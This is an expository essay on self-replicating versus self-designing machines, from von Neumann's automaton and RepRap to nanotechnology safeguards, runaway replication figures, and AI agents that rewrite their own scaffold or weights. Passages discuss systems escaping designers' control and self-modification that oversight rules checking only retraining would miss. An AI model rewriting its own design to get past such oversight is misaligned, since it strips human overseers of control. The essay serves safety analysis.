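# Self-designing machines and machines built to a fixed design, and why the difference matters for safety

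## What it means for a machine to build, copy or design itself

A self-replicating machine makes copies of itself. A self-designing machine deliberately revises its own design or its successor's. Both ideas are older than computers. In *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, Taylor and Dorin (2020) trace discussion of machines that reproduce to the late 1600s, and of machines that also evolve to the decade after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. A machine can be self-replicating without being self-designing, and vice versa. Writers on the safety of such machines disagree about how much this difference matters.

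RepRap, a 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer invented at the University of Bath, is a good example of a machine that copies without designing. It builds objects from computer files by laying down melted plastic in layers, and it can make many of its own parts this way. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) explains that the remaining parts are standard components that anyone can buy cheaply, and that people assemble the kit. It estimates that about 4,500 machines existed after two and a half years. According to the RepRap project's page, the self-made share is 70%, and plans for raising it include circuitry but not electronic chips. Sells's doctoral thesis, *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, describes how the printer made a full set of its printable parts, which were then assembled into a working copy. The printer has no part in drawing up the files, so if a bracket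 keeps snapping, a person has to redesign it.

An AI coding agent is a language model joined to ordinary software that lets it open files and run programs. Some agents can edit that software's source code. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving AI, describes earlier work in which a population of agents proposes changes to its own source code, tests the changed versions and keeps the ones that score best. The current version, rather than a person, writes the code that the next version runs.

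A *design description* is the stored information that a human or machine follows to build a system, such as a tape, a genome or a computer file. A *fixed-design system* builds or copies from a description that it cannot change. *Self-design* means that a system deliberately revises its own description or its successor's. RepRap's design has changed since the first model, but people made every change, so it counts as a fixed-design system.

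### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann presented the first rigorous theory of machines that copy themselves. Arthur Burks edited the lectures after von Neumann's death and published them in 1966 as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*.

Von Neumann started from two observations that both look obvious but contradict each other. Living things produce others as complicated as themselves and, over many generations, more complicated ones. Machine tools, however, are always more complicated than the things people make with them. This seems true in general, because a machine that builds another must contain a full description of the product, plus rules for assembling it, and so ought to be the more complicated of the two. By "complicated" he meant that a thing's operations are involved, not that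 it looks intricate. He wanted to know how machines could have descendants that do more than the originals. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, stresses that copying alone was not the puzzle, since a crystal repeats its own structure as it grows without becoming more complex.

Von Neumann's imagined machine floats among a limitless supply of loose parts of about a dozen kinds: rigid girders, muscles that contract, organs that weld parts together or cut them apart, and switches that pass signals. It picks up parts and joins them by following a description it carries. The description is itself a chain of girders, in which a joint with a side piece stands for 1 and a bare joint for 0. Von Neumann recommended that the description list the building steps in order, like a recipe, instead of the finished arrangement of the parts.

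Write X for any machine and φ(X) for the chain that describes it. The self-reproducing machine has three units.

- The constructor, A, reads φ(X) and builds X out of loose parts, using up the chain as it goes.
- The copier, B, takes in φ(X) and turns out two copies of it, without carrying out any of the instructions.
- The controller, C, starts the other two in the right order, ties their products together and cuts them loose.

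No single unit can reproduce. Suppose, though, that the machine carries a description of itself, so that X is A + B + C. The run then goes like this:

1. At the start there is one machine with one chain: (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C).
2. C starts B, and there are now two chains.
3. C starts A, which builds a second A + B + C and destroys one of the chains in doing so.
4. C ties the new machine to the remaining chain and releases the pair.

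The offspring, (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C), is the same as the parent was at the start. The parent has given its description away, so it cannot reproduce again. Burks notes that making one extra copy of the description at step 2 would leave two complete machines. The argument is less circular than it looks, because von Neumann first specified the three units to work on any X and only then chose an X that contains them.

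In this scheme, the constructor follows the description as a set of instructions, while the copier duplicates it as a row of marks. Taylor and Dorin, in the chapter *From Idea to Reality*, identify this double use as the step that avoids an infinite regress. If the constructor had to build the offspring's description like any other component, the description would have to contain a description of itself, which would need its own description, and so on forever. The copier avoids this problem because it can copy a text without having a description of it. They compare the machine to an enormous Lego kit that can both follow and duplicate its own instruction manual, which is also made of Lego.

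A machine might instead copy itself by inspecting its own body, without using a description. Taylor's *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability* collects von Neumann's reasons for preferring a description stored as a chain of symbols. Reading a chain from one end to the other is much easier than recording how the parts of a three-dimensional machine fit together. A working machine also reacts when probed, whereas the chain is static. Sipper's *Artificial Self-Replication*, a catalogue of research in the field, lists theoretical designs by Richard Laing from the 1970s that do reproduce by self-inspection.

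The double use also settles what a machine passes on. Let the description include a further device, D, which has nothing to do with reproduction. The offspring then has D, and carries a text that mentions D. Suppose now that one element changes at random. A change in the body of A, B or C will usually stop the machine from reproducing properly; the controller might fail to start the copier at the right moment, for instance. Any offspring that it does manage to build comes from the description and not from the damaged body, so the damage itself is not hereditary. A change in the description is a different matter. The constructor builds the altered machine and the copier duplicates the altered text, so the next generation has the change and can hand it on. If the altered passage describes A, B or C, the next generation is sterile. If it describes D, the offspring has a modified device D′ and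 reproduces as well as before:

(A + B + C + D) + φ(A + B + C + D′) → (A + B + C + D′) + φ(A + B + C + D′)

Taylor points out that this layout guarantees a stretch of text that can be changed without harming reproduction. A self-inspecting machine would generally have no such stretch.

Over the following decade, biologists found that cells work in much the same way. Von Neumann himself had likened the instructions to a gene and the copier's work to the duplication of genetic material, in a passage read aloud in a Web of Stories recording.

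In his machine, the constructor reads the chain and the copier duplicates it. No part is designed to alter the chain, so all novelty comes from accidents. In that sense, the field's founding design is a fixed-design system that can still evolve.

### The complexity threshold

Von Neumann concluded that complication "is degenerative below a certain minimum level". Machines below that level can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines as complicated as themselves or more so. His architecture allows this because the copier, though fixed in size, can copy a chain of any length. A parent consisting of A, B and C can therefore start from a description of A + B + C + D and produce more complicated offspring. He thought that above the threshold the process could even become "explosive", with each machine building others of greater ability. But in his scheme, only a designer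 or a lucky error can add the description of D to the chain.

Von Neumann guessed that the threshold lay in the millions of elementary parts, but admitted that he had no good estimate. Any such number depends on what counts as a part. He worked out only one version in detail, a pattern on a grid of squares, each of which can be in 29 states. *From Idea to Reality* reports a 1955 estimate that the machine and its description would together take up about 200,000 squares. The first computer implementation, which was somewhat simplified, appeared only in 1995. In the 1950s, Lionel and Roger Penrose made a much simpler system out of plywood blocks. When someone put a linked group among loose blocks and shook the box, the loose blocks hooked together into more groups of the same form. A handful of blocks can do this because they need little more than shaking and hooks of the right shape. The threshold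 applies to machines that carry the means of building inside them.

Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy (2011) later proved the idea in *The von Neumann threshold of self-reproducing systems*. They define a rank for anything that can generate other things, show that in most cases the rank falls irreversibly from parent to offspring, and show that a machine avoids this decline if and only if its rank meets a certain threshold. They also use the threshold to derive a minimum amount of information that a specification must contain. Their worked example is a simulated robot arm that assembles another arm from its components. Small placement errors grow from one generation to the next until an arm can no longer build its successor, but sensing and correcting the errors stops the decay. Copying errors therefore often end the line of machines without producing anything new.

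### Production and material closure

Von Neumann's machine finds its parts ready-made and needs no fuel or repairs. A physical machine has to get its parts from somewhere, and in the chapter *The Next Evolution*, Taylor and Dorin divide that problem in two. A machine has *production closure* if it can make all its own components, and *material closure* if it can collect from its surroundings all the raw materials its offspring need. Von Neumann's theory outlines how to reach production closure but does not address material closure.

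RepRap has neither production closure nor material closure, and its inventor, Bowyer, did not aim for them. Jones and colleagues call it an assisted self-replicator. They use *autotrophic*, biologists' word for organisms that feed on inorganic matter, for a machine that copies itself from raw materials without help, and they report that nobody had built one. Bowyer reasoned that almost no living thing is self-sufficient either. Clover, for example, needs bees to reproduce and gives them nectar in return. Machines are good at making accurate parts repeatedly but bad at assembling them, while people are the reverse, and a printer can make useful goods for the people who help it. Nine years later, Taylor and Dorin still regarded production closure as unsolved for physical machines in general and material closure as remote. Following the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse, they add that how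 complex a machine needs to be depends on how much its surroundings do for it. A group of machines may also have closure together, since the different machines in a factory could between them make every machine there.

Closure does not determine whether a machine can change its own design. A sealed factory on the Moon could make all its own parts from lunar soil without being able to change its design. A program that rewrites its own code can change its design, but it is far from either kind of closure because it depends on people for its computers and electricity.

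### Three kinds of replicator, and a case outside them

Taylor and Dorin sort self-copying machines by what else they do besides copying. A *standard-replicator* builds faithful copies of itself. An *evo-replicator* also passes on variations, so that natural selection can act on its descendants. A *maker-replicator* manufactures other goods as well as copies. To mine an asteroid, someone could send one maker-replicator, let the population double repeatedly, and then have all the machines dig. The kinds overlap, and von Neumann's design is both an evo-replicator and a maker-replicator.

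People who work on evo-replicators want their machines to evolve, either because they hope to produce advanced AI that way or because they study how life began. People who work on maker-replicators mostly see evolution as a hazard, since machines that develop unexpected abilities may escape their designers' control. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) argue that engineers can prevent evolution, because a machine without von Neumann's ability to build anything describable could still copy itself while being unable to evolve. In a related proposal, the broadcast architecture, the constructors hold no description of what to build and act only on instructions from outside.

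*The Next Evolution* adds a case that fits none of the three definitions, in which a parent machine intentionally designs improved offspring instead of waiting for a good mutation. Science fiction writers such as John W. Campbell and Philip K. Dick had used the idea decades earlier as a way for machines to speed up their own evolution. Taylor and Dorin wrote in 2020 that they were "unaware of any serious scientific investigation" of it. The closest work they knew of, such as Laing's, was on machines that pass acquired characteristics to their offspring.

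That was a fair description of research on self-reproducing machines but too sweeping for computer science as a whole. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), traces programs that work on their own rules back to the 1980s. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO stored its rules of thumb as data that it could rewrite and test, although it relied heavily on a human user to throw out the bad ones. The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber (a co-author of the survey) proposed in 2003, would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such systems had to search through enormous numbers of possible low-level changes. Language models greatly narrow the search because they can propose changes in ordinary language and working code. The survey describes self-improving agents as now moving from research prototypes into deployed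 systems.

### Three ways a design can change

An outside designer can change the description. Users of the RepRap printer post improvements to its files online, and these may be included in later versions. Jones and colleagues compare this to dog breeding. The printer is meant to evolve as the Labrador evolved from the wolf, with people doing all the selecting.

Copying errors can also change a machine's design. Nobody intends these changes, and most are harmful, as von Neumann expected. Any direction the process has comes from selection, because some copies survive and multiply more than others.

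The system can also revise the description on purpose. Here, "on purpose" means something close to what Ren and colleagues call self-improvement, an update that the system itself brings about by obtaining the change and then committing it to its own components. It doesn't imply that the system has an inner life. If each revised version is also better at making revisions, the result may be recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system designs a better successor.

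Real cases mix these routes. Taylor and Dorin point out that a designer could insert chosen mutations into a machine's genetic information, which would be outside design carried out through inheritance. They also imagine a parent that copies the state of its control system into its offspring after a lifetime of learning. The inherited information would then change through experience, without anyone redesigning it. The agents that edit their own source code are another mixture, because each edit is deliberate but the edited agents are kept or discarded according to their test scores. Keeping a design fixed takes a different precaution for each route: controlling who may edit the file, checking that copies are accurate, and limiting what the system itself can write to.

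### What an AI system can revise

An AI system's design is stored in more than one place. One is its *weights*, the numbers inside a neural network, which is the kind of program on which language models run. The weights determine what output the network gives for each input. They are set by *training* rather than written by hand. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's outputs with a target or score and adjusts the weights to make the next outputs slightly better. The principle is more than two centuries old. In 1801, Gauss adjusted the parameters of a predictor to fit noisy observations, and astronomers used its prediction to find the lost dwarf planet Ceres.

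The *training process* is everything that determines a model's weights, including the data, the scoring and the algorithm that adjusts the weights. A change to it may greatly affect the next model but doesn't alter finished ones.

The *scaffold*, which some engineers call a harness, is the ordinary program around the model. It holds the standing instructions (prompts), a memory of earlier work, the tools the model can use and the logic that determines what happens next. Ren and colleagues describe changes to the scaffold as typically faster and easier to undo than changes to the model's weights.

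Existing systems differ in how much of their own design they can change, and *SIA* compares several. The AI Scientist, a 2024 system that proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and writes papers, does not change its own scaffold. Agents that evolve their source code change the scaffold but not the weights. Hyperagents can also edit the rules it uses to make its edits, again with the weights fixed. The system that *SIA* presents changes both scaffold and weights.

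A "frozen" model, one whose weights no longer change, can be part of a system that is still changing. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that rules on AI self-improvement are incomplete when they check only whether anyone has retrained the model, as they often do. A coding agent that rewrites its tools, its tests and its way of dividing up tasks may become able to make changes it could not make before. On this account, a frozen model eventually limits improvement but does not guarantee that the system will behave steadily before it reaches that limit. This is still a hypothesis, because the paper proposes the experiment that would decide the question but does not run it. In its data from 401 software development sessions, the amount of changed code shrinks from one saved revision to the next. Programmers who worked before AI tools existed show the same pattern, so the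 data do not show what causes the levelling off.

Von Neumann's scheme helps to distinguish these parts. Taylor applied it to Tierra, a computer platform on which short programs copy themselves and evolve. He treated the stored program as the description and its behaviour when run as the machine that the description produces. The interpreter, which turns one into the other, belongs mostly to the operating system, so no mutation in a program can alter it. An AI agent can be read the same way, with its weights and scaffold code as the description and the running agent as the machine. An agent that can write to its scaffold but not to its weights can revise one part of its description, but its weights stay as fixed as RepRap's files.

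The line between a system that learns and one that redesigns itself is not sharp, even in the research literature. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 improved with practice, but Ren and colleagues do not class it as fully self-improving, because its learning method never changed. Their survey does count modern agents that update their own weights from experience as self-improving, even though people may have fixed the updating method for those agents too.

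There are four views on what this means for safety. Some people think a fixed design makes self-copying machines safe, while others think copying is dangerous even when the design never changes. A third group thinks self-design is a different kind of danger, and a fourth thinks the difference is only one of degree. They disagree about whether a fixed design stays fixed, whether safeguards survive when a system rewrites itself, and how much of AI design people still do.

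## The view that a fixed design makes self-copying machines safe

The fullest arguments for this view come from work on molecular nanotechnology, the proposed manufacture of objects by machines that place molecules one at a time. The American engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. A machine the size of a bacterium makes very little by itself, so Drexler proposed *assemblers*, which would copy themselves in vast numbers and then work in parallel. This led to fears of "grey goo", runaway assemblers that turn living things into more assemblers. Drexler, Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas reply that copying and evolving are separate abilities, and that an engineer can build a machine that copies itself but cannot evolve.

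Nobody has built an assembler, so the designs in this debate exist only on paper. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, found no consensus on whether manufacturing with atomic precision is feasible. Much of the reasoning about assemblers applies equally to a factory on the Moon or a desktop printer that copies itself.

### Copying without evolving

Freitas and Merkle use three conditions that the biologist John Maynard Smith set for evolution. Replicators must multiply, their offspring must resemble them, and the resemblance must be imperfect, so that some lines survive or reproduce better than others. If every copy is perfect, the population still grows, but natural selection has no inherited differences to act on. A manufacturer who wants a million identical pumps doesn't need those differences and gains nothing from a pump that differs.

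One way to prevent inherited differences is to copy a machine's description so accurately that it hardly ever changes. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* expects advanced nanotechnology to achieve this accuracy. Most of the safeguards that Freitas and Merkle recommend either leave the machine with no description to change or make it very unlikely that a changed machine could reproduce, so they do not depend on perfect copying.

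Freitas and Merkle set the standard of an "inherently safe" replicator. Its design must make it incapable of surviving mutation or of evolving, and it must not compete with living things for resources or use them as raw material. By this standard, a fixed design is necessary for safety but not sufficient. A machine that made perfect copies of itself from wood it gathered in forests would never evolve, but it would still fail the requirement about resources.

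### Keeping the instructions outside the machine

Von Neumann's machine and the assembler that Drexler proposed in 1986 each carry a complete description of themselves. Freitas and Merkle point out that a manufacturing machine doesn't have to. In the *broadcast architecture*, which Drexler described in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, a central computer holds the plans and sends instructions to many constructors. Each constructor carries out an instruction and waits for the next. Drexler suggested sending the instructions as pressure pulses, because a very small machine could detect them with simple mechanical parts.

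Freitas and Merkle compare this to a living cell. The nucleus holds the DNA and sends chemical messages to as many as ten million ribosomes, the structures that build proteins. The ribosomes follow the messages but store no plans. If something blocks the messages, the cell can no longer make proteins or divide. Freitas and Merkle cite an experiment in which blocking the message for a single protein cut its production by 98%.

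A broadcast constructor stores no plans and needs almost none of the machinery for decoding them, which makes it smaller and easier to copy. A parent has no plan to pass on, so there are no inherited instructions for a mutation to alter. The constructor also stops manufacturing and copying itself if its operators stop transmitting instructions.

Philip K. Dick's 1955 story "Autofac", which Freitas and Merkle quote, describes the opposite arrangement. A network of automatic factories keeps using up the Earth's minerals because the survivors of a war cannot tell it that the war is over. Broadcast constructors would have stopped when they lost contact. Freitas and Merkle find the same principle in the rules of BattleBots, a televised robot-fighting contest, which require a robot's motors and weapons to lose power within one second of losing the remote control signal.

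Constructors that receive their plans by broadcast cannot change the design themselves, but the people at the central computer can send a different plan whenever they like. Freitas and Merkle count this as an advantage because the same constructors can switch to a new product. Safety then depends on who or what controls the computer. Freitas and Merkle think the case for safety is clearest when the computer is an ordinary large machine under direct human control. A malicious operator, or a program with permission to write its own plans, would have the same power over the constructors.

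In a 1967 article, Konrad Zuse had also suggested keeping the control information outside the machine. According to Taylor and Dorin's chapter *More Recent Developments*, he accepted that this raises the question of how far the machine is really copying itself. He still expected it to be the most useful arrangement in practice.

### Withholding a part

The *vitamin architecture* makes a replicator depend on outside materials, much as broadcasting makes it depend on outside information. A vitamin is a part that a replicator needs but cannot make. The RepRap project uses the word for components such as the 8 mm steel rods in its printers. RepRap uses vitamins as a practical compromise, whereas Freitas and Merkle would choose them deliberately as a safeguard.

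Freitas and Merkle's proposed assembler, for example, builds things out of carbon and hydrogen, which it gets from acetylene gas. The tips of its tools also contain silicon and tin, and Freitas and Merkle calculate that one new assembler needs 30 atoms of each. If an operator wants only hydrocarbon products and leaves silicon and tin out of the supply, the machine can keep manufacturing but can't copy itself. To get more assemblers, the operator adds the vitamin, a trace of a compound that contains both elements.

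Biologists have used the same method. Freitas and Merkle describe gut bacteria from which researchers removed the gene for making thymidine, a component of DNA. The bacteria find thymidine in the gut, but outside it they die within 72 hours. This wouldn't stop bacteria that reached another gut, where they would also find thymidine. Making them depend on a chemical that doesn't occur in nature is safer, and Freitas and Merkle describe this as a common safeguard for artificial cells.

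A vitamin limits where a machine can reproduce but doesn't keep its description from changing. In principle, a line of machines that could mutate might find a substitute for the missing part. This is a reason to combine vitamins with broadcasting, as Freitas and Merkle recommend. Their example comes from the nanotechnology company Zyvex, whose engineers planned to have tiny robotic arms on two surfaces build more arms, doubling the number from 1 to 2 to 4 and so on until the surfaces were full. The arms would depend on outside sources for power, control signals and ready-made parts, so a stray arm could do nothing.

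In both architectures, safety comes from physically separating the replicator from something it needs. A safeguard inside the replicator depends on the replicator's own parts still working. Plant breeders tried an internal safeguard, "terminator" genes meant to stop modified crops from spreading their genes to nearby fields, but Freitas and Merkle report only limited success.

### Narrow constructors and blueprints

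Some replicators would still have to carry their own descriptions. For these, Freitas and Merkle propose undoing two of von Neumann's choices. He wanted to explain how machines could have more complicated descendants, so he gave his machine the features required for evolution, which a designer who wants to prevent evolution can leave out.

One of these features is *universality*, the constructor's ability to build anything that a description can specify. A constructor without it might handle only the twenty kinds of part in its own body and join them only in the ways its body requires. If an error in the description specifies a different part or a new kind of joint, construction stops. The machine can still copy itself, but most altered descriptions specify something it can't build. The drawback is that it can make fewer kinds of product, and people want maker-replicators for the other things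 they make. Broadcasting avoids this drawback because the constructor can stay versatile while the plans are kept elsewhere.

The other feature is the form of the description. A *blueprint* lists the parts and where each one goes, while a *developmental recipe* lists the steps that produce them. Von Neumann recommended the recipe. A blueprint for a four-legged table gives the length of each leg separately, so one wrong number makes the table wobble. A recipe might instead include the steps of cutting one leg and then cutting three more to match, so one wrong number makes the table taller or shorter but still stable.

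Errors in a recipe can therefore produce large changes that still work, because later steps adjust to earlier ones. Freitas and Merkle explain that a mutation affecting an early stage of development can transform the whole body, while one affecting a late stage may only adjust a detail. Selection can thus act on both large and small variations. Changes in timing have similar effects. Freitas and Merkle mention frog species that have lost the tadpole stage and still grow into normal adults, and the axolotl, a Mexican salamander that becomes sexually mature in its tadpole-like form.

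A recipe can also be far shorter than a blueprint. Freitas and Merkle estimate that specifying every atom of a 100 kg human body would take about 10²⁹ bits if the atoms were arranged at random. The chromosomes hold just under 10¹⁰ bits, so each bit of the genetic recipe corresponds, on average, to about 10¹⁹ bits of the atom-by-atom list. Changing one bit of a recipe can therefore affect the whole body, whereas changing one bit of a blueprint affects only the detail it specifies, and in a precise machine the changed part usually no longer fits its neighbours. The blueprint is therefore safer but longer, although a machine made of many identical parts would need a much shorter blueprint than a human body.

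### Drexler's argument from brittleness

Drexler goes further and argues that the kinds of machines engineers normally build are unlikely to evolve at all. *Intelligent design vs. natural selection*, a 2009 post on the website Futurismic, reproduces his summary. A system can evolve only if it regularly tolerates significant structural changes that arrive one at a time and without coordination. It must still work well enough to compete after every change on the way to a better design.

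Living things have to meet that condition, and Drexler thinks it has shaped how they are organised and how they develop. Machines don't, because engineers can change many parts of a design together, and an intermediate version can be useful as an idea even if it would never run. As an example, the post contrasts a brain, which still works after losing some parts, with a computer processor, which does not. Drexler concludes that anyone who wanted a molecular replicator to evolve would have to pursue evolvability as "a distinct and challenging goal".

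Freitas and Merkle quote a related argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Organisms evolve easily because evolution produced them through small steps that each worked. Human designers make large jumps and produce machines whose precise arrangements break easily. Random damage to such a machine is unlikely to produce another working design, let alone a better one. This reasoning doesn't cover machines that engineers design with evolutionary algorithms, which search for good designs through many small random changes. Some small changes to a machine designed this way would probably produce other working designs.

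A commentary from the Foresight Institute, a US nanotechnology think tank, makes a sharper objection. Evolution acts on the genome rather than the body, so a rigid body does not rule it out. If a machine had a highly compressed genome, changing one bit could replace all its quarter-inch pipes with half-inch ones, along with the matching valves and supports. Ten coordinated changes in the body would then take only one change in the genome. This is a good objection for machines built from recipes, but a blueprint that lists every pipe and valve separately would still need all ten changes, so Drexler's argument is much stronger for machines that use blueprints.

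Engineers don't always build brittle machines. Calcott (2014) describes how they, and software engineers in particular, deal with complex systems that must work now and be easy to modify later. Freitas and Merkle's design rules advise against mixing the descriptions of two parents, letting different kinds of replicator exchange information, and allowing descriptions to grow longer. They also mention using a checksum, a number calculated from the description, to block copying if the description has changed. These precautions suggest that a safety-minded designer has to protect brittleness, and that a designer with other priorities might gradually lose it.

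### The proposed ban

Freitas and Merkle conclude that national and international law should forbid designing or building self-replicating machines that aren't inherently safe. The ban would cover machines that can evolve, as well as machines that compete with living things, even if they never change. Merkle has called self-replicating devices that can function on their own in nature "a fine thing to relinquish". He and Freitas also helped write the Foresight Institute's voluntary guidelines for nanotechnology, which take a similar position.

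Freitas and Merkle think a ban is needed partly because unsafe designs may be tempting. They expect that hardware that can evolve freely would probably gain new abilities faster than centrally planned hardware. To deal with anyone who broke the ban, they rely on defences like those that already exist against harmful organisms, which they expect to work at least as well against machines.

Freitas and Merkle also argue that replication is nothing new. Farmers raise crops and animals, brewers grow yeast, and since 1982 the drug company Eli Lilly has used engineered bacteria to make human insulin. These examples show that people can benefit from replicators and manage many of their risks, but they are weaker evidence that fixed designs are safe, because all of these organisms can evolve. Freitas and Merkle themselves mention bacteria that have evolved resistance to antibiotics.

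### Factories instead of free-standing replicators

By 2004, Drexler was arguing that manufacturers didn't need self-replicating machines. He and Chris Phoenix, another nanotechnology researcher, made the case in the paper "Safe exponential manufacturing". That June, Drexler summed up the paper in a newspaper article, *You have been 'grey gooed'*, saying that molecular manufacturing is simpler and more efficient with systems that don't replicate themselves. He complained that talk of grey goo had drawn attention away from serious issues such as strategic competition.

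Their alternative is the *nanofactory*, in which tiny fabricators stay fixed in place and pass their products along. Freitas and Merkle summarise Drexler's 1992 design. Small organic molecules enter in solution, and the first machines sort and orient them. Later stages join small pieces into larger ones, until the factory delivers an object of about 1 kg and 20 cm across. The cycle takes about an hour. Phoenix's earlier paper, *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, works out how to combine large numbers of programmable fabricators into one such system.

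Production can still grow exponentially, as the title of the 2004 paper implies. If the owners of one factory used it to make a second, then used both to make two more, and so on, they would have 1,024 factories after ten rounds. But no small machine in the process could leave, find its own materials and multiply. Phoenix and Drexler argued that the factories don't need to be able to move, use natural resources or mutate in small steps. They also called for a ban on building anything like a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine.

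A factory-made device can be simpler because it doesn't have to carry the means of copying itself. Freitas and Merkle give the example of medical devices that a manufacturer could make in a controlled plant and a doctor could inject and later remove. These would be smaller and better suited to their task than devices that also had to reproduce inside a patient.

The case that nanofactories are safe depends less on their fixed design than on what they need from outside. Another commentary from the Foresight Institute calls self-replication a poor measure of risk and compares two nanofactories, one supplied with canisters of fairly pure acetylene and the other with cassettes of ready-made blocks. People could disagree about which one really copies itself, since the supplier of the blocks has already done much of the construction. Neither could find its materials outdoors, and that matters more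 to the risk of runaway copying than whether it counts as a replicator.

### Machines that have to cope with the unexpected

Phoenix and Drexler's argument is much less convincing to people who want a machine to work far from any supplier, especially in space. In 1980, a NASA team led by Richard Laing, with Freitas as a member, carried out what Taylor and Dorin consider the most substantial study yet of self-reproducing technology for exploring and exploiting other planets. One of the team's ideas was a factory that would grow on the Moon. The team reasoned in its report that a machine able to survive and reproduce in largely unstructured surroundings would probably also need "a certain amount of automatic or self-reprogramming".

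In a factory hall, parts arrive in known positions and conditions hardly change, but a machine on the Moon might run into a different ore, a buried boulder or a failed sensor with no replacement nearby. Designers can't list every such case in advance, so the machine needs some way to adjust its own instructions. Gerald Sussman, a computer scientist at MIT, makes a related point about engineering in general. In *Building Robust Systems* (2007), he defines robust systems as those that behave acceptably in more situations than their designers anticipated, and argues that the most robust ones are also easy to adapt with small modifications. If he is right, the brittleness that keeps Drexler's machines from evolving would also make them bad at surviving outdoors. But people could make those modifications, so a system that is easy to adapt doesn't have to adapt itself.

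Some engineers want machines that adapt themselves. *AutoFac* (2021) proposes self-replicating robots that would keep adapting, potentially for years, as their goals and surroundings changed. Taylor and Dorin, commenting on the NASA report in *More Recent Developments*, warn that any capacity for change or evolution could lead to unforeseen and possibly catastrophic outcomes. Designers therefore have to weigh the risk of unexpected behavior against the risk that a fixed design will fail outside controlled surroundings.

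Some kinds of self-reprogramming are less worrying than others. A digging machine might learn to dig differently in hard ground without altering the description from which its offspring are built, so each new machine would start from the original design. The risk grows if a parent can pass on what it has learned. Freitas and Merkle similarly consider a replicator less safe if it can gather information from more varied sources around it or give its offspring a more versatile memory. An engineer could let each machine learn during its lifetime and erase what it has learned before it reproduces. This may not be enough on the Moon, because a machine that needs a different furnace for the local ore has to change its design as well as its behaviour.

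Freitas and Merkle's main answer to the dilemma is to control the surroundings. If people keep replicators inside a plant, with pure feedstock and a steady signal, the machines have little to adapt to. On Earth the drawbacks are fairly small, because factories already work this way and their products can go anywhere. This approach rules out replicators that live freely in the environment, which Merkle was happy to give up. It may also make the system less resilient. Freitas and Merkle prefer central control for safety, but they accept that local control works better under damage, growth and change.

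Controlling self-copying machines from outside has much greater drawbacks in space. The NASA team considered a lunar factory that workers on Earth would operate remotely, and a radio signal reaches the Moon in just over a second. A signal to Mars can take more than 20 minutes, which is too long for directing a machine's every movement. A computer sent with the machines could broadcast to them locally, but no person would be there to switch it off. Taylor and Dorin describe a 2013 proposal by Philip Metzger and colleagues that begins with remotely controlled equipment on the Moon. This equipment can't yet fully copy itself, but the aim is for it to become fully self-sustaining. If the plan succeeded, the factory would no longer need supplies from Earth, so people on Earth could no longer stop it by withholding them.

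## The view that copying is dangerous even when the design never changes

A machine that never revises its design can still do great harm if there are enough copies of it. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, distinguish two risks of runaway copying. It could produce far too many machines, and it could produce machines whose form and function have changed in ways nobody wanted. People who think copying is dangerous even without design changes can accept that engineers know how to prevent evolution, but they reply that a fixed design removes only the second risk.

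In a 1972 lecture that Freitas and Merkle quote, the physicist Freeman Dyson described the danger of machines multiplying. He imagined an "egg machine" that would grow into an industrial complex of any size, able to build cities, launch spacecraft or raise chickens. People would control its programs throughout, but Dyson still warned that unwise use offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster". The Foresight Institute also treats multiplication as a separate hazard. In its guidelines for nanotechnology, it discourages mutation and also asks designers to limit how far a replicating system can proliferate and to make it traceable.

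### How fast the numbers grow

Any replicator, even a standard-replicator, can multiply exponentially. Ellery and Eiben want to build self-replicating machines on the Moon that each make two copies per generation for 13 generations. If every machine survives and keeps copying, the population triples each generation, from 1 to 3 to 9 to 27, and reaches 3¹³, or 1,594,323, after 13 generations.

Ellery and Eiben give a figure of about 2 million for the same case. Their formula, with r for the number of copies per generation and m for the number of generations, is

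P = (1 + r)¹ + (1 + r)² + … + (1 + r)ᵐ

With r = 2 and m = 13 this comes to 2,391,483. The formula adds up the populations at the end of every generation, so it counts a surviving machine again in each later generation. This overstates how many machines there are, though it would be a sensible measure of the total work they had done. The error is smaller than one generation's growth and makes little difference to the argument. Whether older machines keep copying matters far more. If each machine made its two copies once and then did other work, there would be only 16,383 machines after 13 generations, about 1% as many.

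Even a short delay matters when a population triples each generation. An operator who meant to stop after 13 generations but acted one generation late would have 4,782,969 machines instead of 1,594,323, all built exactly to the original design.

A population cannot grow like this for long, because it runs out of space, materials or energy. How much damage it does before then depends on which of these runs out first, and when.

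### Freitas's study of global ecophagy

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could reduce the biosphere to dust "in a matter of days". In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) tried to work out whether that was physically possible. He called the worldwide conversion of living things into replicators *global ecophagy*. His calculations apply even if the replicators never change their design.

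He starts with the smallest machine that he thinks could do the job. It has about 70 million atoms, which makes it about as heavy as the smallest living cells, and it copies itself in 100 seconds. Living things weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg in total and are 23% carbon, enough for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of machines made mostly of carbon. If copying speed were the only limit, the mass of machines at time t would be

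M(t) = M₀ × e^(t/τ)

where M₀ is the mass of the first machine and τ is the replication time. Reaching 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg from a single machine takes about 76 replication times, or 7,600 seconds. That is just over two hours, so on this measure Drexler's "days" was cautious.

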